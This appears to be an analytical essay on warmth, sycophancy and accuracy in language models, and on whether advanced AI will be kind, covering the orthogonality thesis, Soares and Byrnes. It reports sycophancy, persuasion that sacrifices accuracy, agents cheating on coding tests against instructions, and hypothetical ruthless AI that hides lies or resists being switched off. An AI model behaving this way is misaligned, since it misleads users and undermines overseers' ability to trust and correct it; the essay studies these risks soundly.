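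Researchers have also studied sycophancy by pushing a model's activations along the direction that represents a concept, which strengthens that concept in the model. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues found that pushing Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "happy" or "loving" made it more sycophantic, while pushing it away from them made it harsher.

These positive emotions do not seem to increase sycophancy by making a model seek approval. In experiments on two open models, Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, pushing the models towards approval-seeking did increase sycophancy, but only because that direction overlapped with the one for happiness, love and pride. When the experimenters subtracted the overlap, the rest of the approval-seeking direction reduced sycophancy, while the rest of the positive-emotion direction still increased it. The replies sounded warm either way, so a warm tone and sycophancy are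 at least partly separable inside these models. The directions came from short stories written to evoke each emotion, and nobody has shown that models rely on them when they flatter people in ordinary conversations.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Training a model to persuade people can also make it less accurate, although persuasion often means arguing against what someone believes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report experiments, later published in *Science*, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models that tried to persuade them of an assigned position. The researchers measured how far opinions moved and had another model, which they had checked against professional fact-checkers, rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims.

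In one experiment, a reward model predicted how much each possible reply would change the participant's mind, and the system sent the most promising of at least 12 replies. This made open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. Training the models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and did not detectably increase persuasion.

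The instructions mattered more. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. If we assume 25 and 10 claims per conversation, the model made about 16 true and 9 false claims when told to focus on facts, compared with 8 true and 2 false otherwise.

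This drop cannot be due to lost ability, because the model was the same and only its instructions had changed. The falsehoods themselves did not seem to persuade people either. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims look like a by-product of saying so much, since a model that keeps adding claims may run out of reliable ones.

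Persuasion does not seem to depend much on accuracy either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of claims explained 89% of the variance in persuasive impact between conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Rewarding a model for persuasion alone therefore does little to encourage fact-checking. Developers could count only accurate claims towards the reward, but this would probably make the model somewhat less persuasive.

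### Training warmth without the errors

The easiest remedy is to tell a model when to be warm. When Shi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 62%. With a prompt that asked for warmth only on emotional subjects, it scored 75%. But this prompt also made it less empathetic than a plain prompt did in conversations about mental health, apparently because the model overapplied the warning against unnecessary warmth. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini was still sycophantic, siding with the user 89% of the time.

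Rewarding empathy directly has had mixed results. Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model more empathetic. Its mathematics and logic scores held steady, but its factual recall and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points. The reward included another model's rating of the reply's accuracy but did not check the reply against a known answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' conversations with clients.

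Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried something close to the therapist idea, but measured harmful answers instead of factual errors. They rewrote training conversations so that the user was disagreeable (sceptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure) while the assistant stayed warm and calmed things down. The rewritten conversations contain many examples of the assistant being warm without giving way.

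Before any of this training, a Llama model complied with 94% of the harmful requests in a test. Training on ordinary empathetic conversations lowered this only to 90%, but training on an existing set of conversations with disagreeable users lowered it to 51%. A Qwen model complied with 40% of the requests at first, 75% after training on ordinary empathetic conversations and 36% after training on conversations with disagreeable users.

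Cheung and Yang then rewrote one set of conversations in different ways to see which side mattered. Making only the users disagreeable improved safety but did not increase warmth. When they also rewrote the assistant's replies, all four of their models became both warmer and safer than before training. Scores on a test of academic knowledge fell slightly. The method has not yet been tested with sad users who hold false factual beliefs, the situation in which Ibrahim and colleagues' models had the most trouble.

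Any remedy also needs a measure that distinguishes kindness from flattery. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose calling a reply sycophantic only if the user has signalled a belief or wish and the reply moves towards it, becoming less truthful or less careful as a result, so sympathy alone would not count. *FIGS* (2026) tests a similar distinction with 50 pairs of replies. The replies in each pair share a warm opening and the same reasoning, but one ends with the conclusion that the facts support and the other simply agrees with the user.

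People may not want as much agreement as sycophantic models give them. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had study participants rate replies ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. They rated the critical replies coldest and, overall, the supportive but balanced replies warmest. For conflicts in personal relationships, however, warmth ratings rose again for the most sycophantic replies. Training a model on users' ratings of those conversations could still reward flattery.

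## Should correlations in existing minds shape what we expect of highly capable AI?

Someone who has worked with many brilliant but tactless people may expect a brilliant AI to be tactless too. Others hope that great intelligence will bring kindness. Both expectations depend on the same four premises:

1. The two traits are correlated in the minds we know.
2. Something in the way those minds work causes the correlation.
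3. The same cause acts in AI systems.
4. It still acts when those systems are far more capable than any person.

It is doubtful whether genius and tactlessness are even correlated. In questionnaires, correlations between empathizing and systemizing have ranged from −0.21 to +0.22. On tests with right answers, people who reason well are slightly better than average at reading others. Where a negative correlation exists, selective hiring may have caused it.

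A correlation with a well-understood cause can also be useless for predicting the traits of a different kind of mind. Taller schoolchildren tend to know more words because they are older. A giraffe is tall for other reasons, so its height isn't evidence of a large vocabulary. Likewise, an AI system may be good at mathematics for reasons that have little to do with why some people are.

### Which causes could reach a language model?

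The most literal possible cause of a trade-off is a shortage of brain tissue. Childbirth and the brain's energy needs limit how much tissue a person can have, but a developer can add parameters to a model, so a shortage of capacity probably matters only in very small models.

People have limited time to learn. A teenager who spends every evening on chess misses conversations with friends, but a model can train on both chess manuals and conversations. Developers do have limited staff and money, so a company that puts its best researchers on mathematics may neglect social skill for a while. More researchers could correct the resulting imbalance.

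Baron-Cohen's group attributes part of the human pattern to genes and to testosterone in the womb. An AI model has neither, but it could pick up their effects indirectly because it learns from what people write about one another. If novels and forum posts portray mathematicians as awkward, a model playing a great mathematician may write awkwardly. The link could even be stronger in the model than in people, since fiction exaggerates. But it would come from how the model portrays mathematicians, so telling the model to play a tactful one should remove much of the awkwardness.

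Career selection happens outside the mind, so a model cannot learn it from text. But developers could create a similar effect by dropping only the models that are neither excellent at coding nor delightful to talk to. As with a university's admitted students, this selection would produce a negative correlation between the two traits among the remaining models, even if improving a model's coding never harmed its tact.

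Human norms of politeness are the cause most likely to carry over to AI, because both training text and raters' preferences reflect them. These norms may explain some of the errors that followed warmth training. But a conflict between being polite and being accurate is no reason to think that a model that reasons well will understand people badly.

The cause of the positive correlation between analytic and social ability should carry over more easily to highly capable AI. People and programs both have to infer from evidence to understand people, as the gains of Wu and colleagues' models suggest.

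### How far a correlation should move a forecast

An invented example shows how little the stereotype should count for. Suppose someone finds each of the four premises 70% likely, given the ones before it. The chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or about 25%. Suppose also that the correlation, if it carries over, is −0.21, and that an AI's analytic score is two standard deviations above the human average. The expected shift in its social score is then

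0.25 × 2 × (−0.21) ≈ −0.1 standard deviations

On the scale of an IQ test, that is about a point and a half. It would lower an estimated 50% chance that the AI is better with people than the average person to about 46%. With the correlation of +0.29 from ability tests instead of −0.21, the estimate would be 56%. If the AI already exists, an hour of testing its social skill would be far more informative than either calculation.

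Forecasts about AI far beyond the human range are weaker still. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes human minds as a small cluster in the space of all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the slapstick comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains had nearly the same design. A correlation among people describes only how minds vary within that cluster.

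Suppose an AI scored ten standard deviations above the human average for analytic skill. Extending the straight line for a correlation of −0.21 would give an expected social score 2.1 standard deviations below average, worse than about 98% of people. But if scores follow a bell curve, we would not expect anyone alive to score more than about 6.5 standard deviations above average, so we could not use human data to check whether the line holds at ten.

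A slight curve in the relationship would reverse the forecast. Let A be the analytic score in standard deviations, and suppose the expected social score is −0.21A + 0.03A² instead of −0.21A. At two standard deviations, the curved formula gives −0.30 and the linear one gives −0.42, a difference that a study of 500 people could easily miss. At ten, the curved formula gives +0.9 and the linear one gives −2.1. The cause of the correlation may also stop operating, as it did for the burying beetles with large carcasses.

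### Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

Philosophers who write about advanced AI mostly rely on arguments about goals rather than human correlations. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be, meaning the things it wants for their own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent system could therefore aim to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island or make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may be unable to have complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

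Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, starts by noting that famous scientists have been left-wing and right-wing, humanitarian (Darwin) and vindictive (Newton), and that a few did great evil. Armstrong takes this as a hint that intelligence does little to determine ethics. A hand-picked list cannot rule out a modest correlation, but it does show that brilliant people can have very different characters.

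The main argument does not depend on that list. Armstrong points out that anyone who denies the thesis must believe in some goal that no highly capable system could have. They must also believe that a whole society would fail to build a system with that goal, even if it badly wanted to and had a million years and vast resources. That is very hard to believe of a goal like making paperclips. Armstrong therefore defends a narrower version, in which high intelligence constrains an agent's final goals extremely little, setting aside goals that are unmanageably complex or refer to the agent's own intelligence.

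But Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible. Intelligence and kindness could be correlated in the systems that developers actually build and the thesis would still be true, just as people of any nationality can be any height even though the Dutch are taller on average than the Japanese. Critics complain that some writers defend the claim about possibility and then rely on a much stronger one, that advanced AI will probably be indifferent to people. The stronger claim needs its own argument, and Bostrom offered one in 2012, that simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. Language models have made this less clear, because developers now routinely train on human text and nobody has to write the values down as a formula.

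Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb values along with knowledge from human writing, which shows what people consider important as well as what they believe. Heylighen also thinks intelligence could not work without values. Any real decision has more possible consequences than a computer could examine, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Values direct attention to the consequences that matter, such as guests' allergies when someone is planning a dinner party.

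A capable mind does need a way to tell what is relevant, but it can learn what people care about without caring about it too, just as a burglar can benefit from knowing what a family treasures. Heylighen adds that language models take their goals from users' prompts and have no drive of their own towards survival or dominance. They may have no drive to survive, but many of the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated on coding tests although their instructions forbade it. Training and context can evidently lead a model to act against its instructions.

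*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) makes a different argument against the thesis. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible but argues that one would be unlikely to survive competition. As such a system learned more physics, it would have to keep translating the everyday idea of a paperclip into new concepts, and it would lose ground to rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake. One objection is that a system with a silly goal needs to win only once, if it then prevents any rival from appearing. The essay responds that holding such a position would itself require ever more intelligence. Even if the essay is right, the winning systems would want to become cleverer, but they would not necessarily love humans, as the essay acknowledges.

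### Was human kindness an accident?

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that we should not expect AI to become kind the way people did. Our ancestors' kindness presumably helped them form alliances and so raise more children. But a mind could win allies without caring about them, for instance by building a long record of honest dealing or letting others inspect its plans.

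Soares also thinks human kindness depends on peculiarities of the brain. People may imagine other minds using the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain hurts a little. An AI might represent other people's pain in a separate format and feel nothing. Kindness also has many adjustable details, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating end it. A mind in which these details were different might not seem kind to us.

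Soares thinks that even if training made an AI kind, the kindness might not last. Suppose the AI notices that it wants to help people in front of its camera but not people far away. It could resolve the inconsistency by caring about everyone or by caring about no one, and the outcome could depend on small differences in how it reflects.

Critics reply that developers do not have to repeat human evolution. They train models on text written by people who had already evolved, and a model might copy the result without the history. The huge number of possible unkind minds also does not make a kind one unlikely. Nearly all possible settings of a network's parameters would produce gibberish, yet training reliably finds settings that produce grammatical English.

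The comparison with grammar is only partly reassuring. Training can directly correct bad grammar and unkind behaviour because both are visible in the text, but it can't directly correct an unkind motive behind considerate behaviour. A model that is polite because it cares about the user may produce exactly the same transcript as one that is polite because politeness earns a high score. Soares's argument gives good reason to doubt that kindness will appear by itself, but much less reason to think that developers cannot produce it on purpose.

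### Learning to be human from human text

The case for expecting human social traits in AI rests on how developers train language models. To predict what a good nurse will say to a frightened patient, a model has to represent something about how considerate people behave. Fine-tuning can then make the model behave this way by default, and human raters can reward it for doing so. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that a digital copy of a human brain might similarly inherit the original person's motives and perhaps keep some of them as it became more intelligent, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

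A language model is a much looser copy of a human mind. It learns from the writing of swindlers and bullies as well as nurses, and from novelists who can portray all of them convincingly. Supporters can reply that this is why developers train models further, to select considerate characters from the many learned in pretraining. The strength of that reply depends largely on whether the model still acts considerately in situations that the further training didn't cover.

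The traits that models pick up from people will include vices. A model that learned human manners perfectly would tell white lies and sometimes give way to a confident majority. People also tend to behave worse when they have great power over others, and a model that copied them faithfully might do the same. Similarity to humans is therefore only partly reassuring, especially in a system that people intend to put in charge of something.

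### Byrnes on approval

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the research organisation Astera, agrees that language models have picked up human decency by imitation. But he expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to be ruthless unless researchers find a way to prevent it. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) describes two ways for an AI to achieve something impressive. It can imitate skilled people and copy their restraint as well. Or it can search for whatever actions bring about certain outcomes, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. Such a system takes any shortcut that works. If its goal is to make people happy, it may drug them, and if its trainers punish lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught.

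People pursue outcomes too, and most are not ruthless. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes attributes this to two innate rewards. Sympathy Reward makes people feel good when someone they like is happy. Approval Reward makes them feel good when someone they like or admire thinks well of them, and imagining that approval produces a fainter version of the feeling. On this account, a woman who returns a lost wallet when nobody is watching enjoys imagining her friends' approval, even though they will never hear about it. Reinforcement learning systems have no such reward unless programmers add one, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how. His account of the brain circuits involved is still a hypothesis.

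A reader objected to Byrnes that human inventors pursue outcomes with their social instincts intact, so a model might learn both from them. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and expected to develop new sciences, as humanity did. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks only a test of what works would do, and that over centuries it would dilute whatever the models had learned from people. He says today's models can imitate a man before and after he spends a month studying mathematics, but have not learned the process by which he learned it.

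When Byrnes wrote this in February 2026, he thought that models relying on imitation would never get far beyond human knowledge. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If those agents were language models with extensive reinforcement learning, as seems likely, then either imitation goes further than Byrnes expected or reinforcement learning has already added much of the consequentialism he fears. His theory predicts that progress from reinforcement learning will make models more ruthless, and researchers can now test this prediction on existing systems.

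Byrnes tentatively prefers a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AI that hates being confused, takes pride in being right and tells people things they don't want to hear. He would not simply copy human social drives into an AI, because one that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval might brainwash them. He notes that most people do not regard someone who keeps pressing an argument as kind or helpful, so an AI that modelled itself on ordinary ideas of helpfulness might still be sycophantic.

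Byrnes presents the disagreeable nerd as a design. He chooses the motive because of how it would affect an AI that people rely on for unwelcome advice. This doesn't imply that rigorous minds are disagreeable by nature, and among people, agreeableness is unrelated to intelligence.

Byrnes also worries that human honesty may depend on the risk of getting caught, which would hardly matter to an AI much cleverer than everyone around it. But he says he dreads being caught in a lie even when the listener would not mind, yet happily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public. That looks more like pride in being honest than fear of disapproval. He concludes that such pride could survive a large imbalance of power, but only if designers build it in correctly. His introspection alone is weak evidence for this, as he would probably admit, since he expects his own plan to fail and prefers it only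 because the alternatives look worse.

### Understanding without caring

Much of this disagreement is about what AI will care about, and there is less reason to disagree about how well it will understand people. Training a model to predict human text rewards it for working out what people believe and want, and a system with almost any goal that involves people will do better if it can predict them. Bostrom's paperclip maker would need to anticipate its suppliers, its competitors and anyone who might switch it off. Highly capable AI will therefore probably understand people very well, although recognizing that someone is hurt may remain easier for models than knowing what to say.

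Understanding people would not by itself make an AI care about them. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a mind can understand human morality perfectly without adopting any of it. Some people with psychopathic personalities are good at inferring what others think and feel but have little concern for them. In people, the same upbringing often develops both understanding and concern, so we get used to treating understanding as a sign of concern. But an AI could acquire understanding from prediction alone.

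High scores on theory-of-mind tests should raise our estimate of how well an AI could comfort, teach or manipulate someone, but barely change our estimate of its intentions. A warm tone is not much better evidence that the AI cares, since developers can train it directly.

### What developers and users select for

Armstrong notes that particular teams, with particular methods and purposes, will build the first advanced AIs. These teams will aim for a small subset of the possible goals, so what they reward is better evidence about the goals their AIs will have than how many goals are possible. They may fail to give an AI the goals they intended, or succeed and find that they chose the wrong goals.

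Users' preferences will also shape these systems. A developer might train 20 versions of a model and release the one that users rate highest. Users notice warmth at once but often cannot check accuracy, so suppose each version's rating is its warmth plus a quarter of its accuracy, both measured in standard deviations. If warmth and accuracy are unrelated, the winner will typically be 1.8 standard deviations above average in warmth and 0.45 above average in accuracy. If their correlation is −0.5, the winner will be just as warm but 0.5 below average in accuracy.

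In this example, choosing by ratings lowers accuracy whenever the weight users give to accuracy, relative to warmth, is smaller than the size of the negative correlation between the two. A developer can avoid the loss by finding ways to make models both warm and accurate, which weakens the correlation, or by checking facts before counting the ratings, which increases the weight on accuracy.

Two equally capable models could end up with very different standards of candour if they are used in different products. A programmer soon finds out that a coding agent was wrong, because the program crashes, but someone who asks a companionship app whether to forgive a brother may never learn that the advice was bad. Flattery is therefore most likely to survive in the companionship app.
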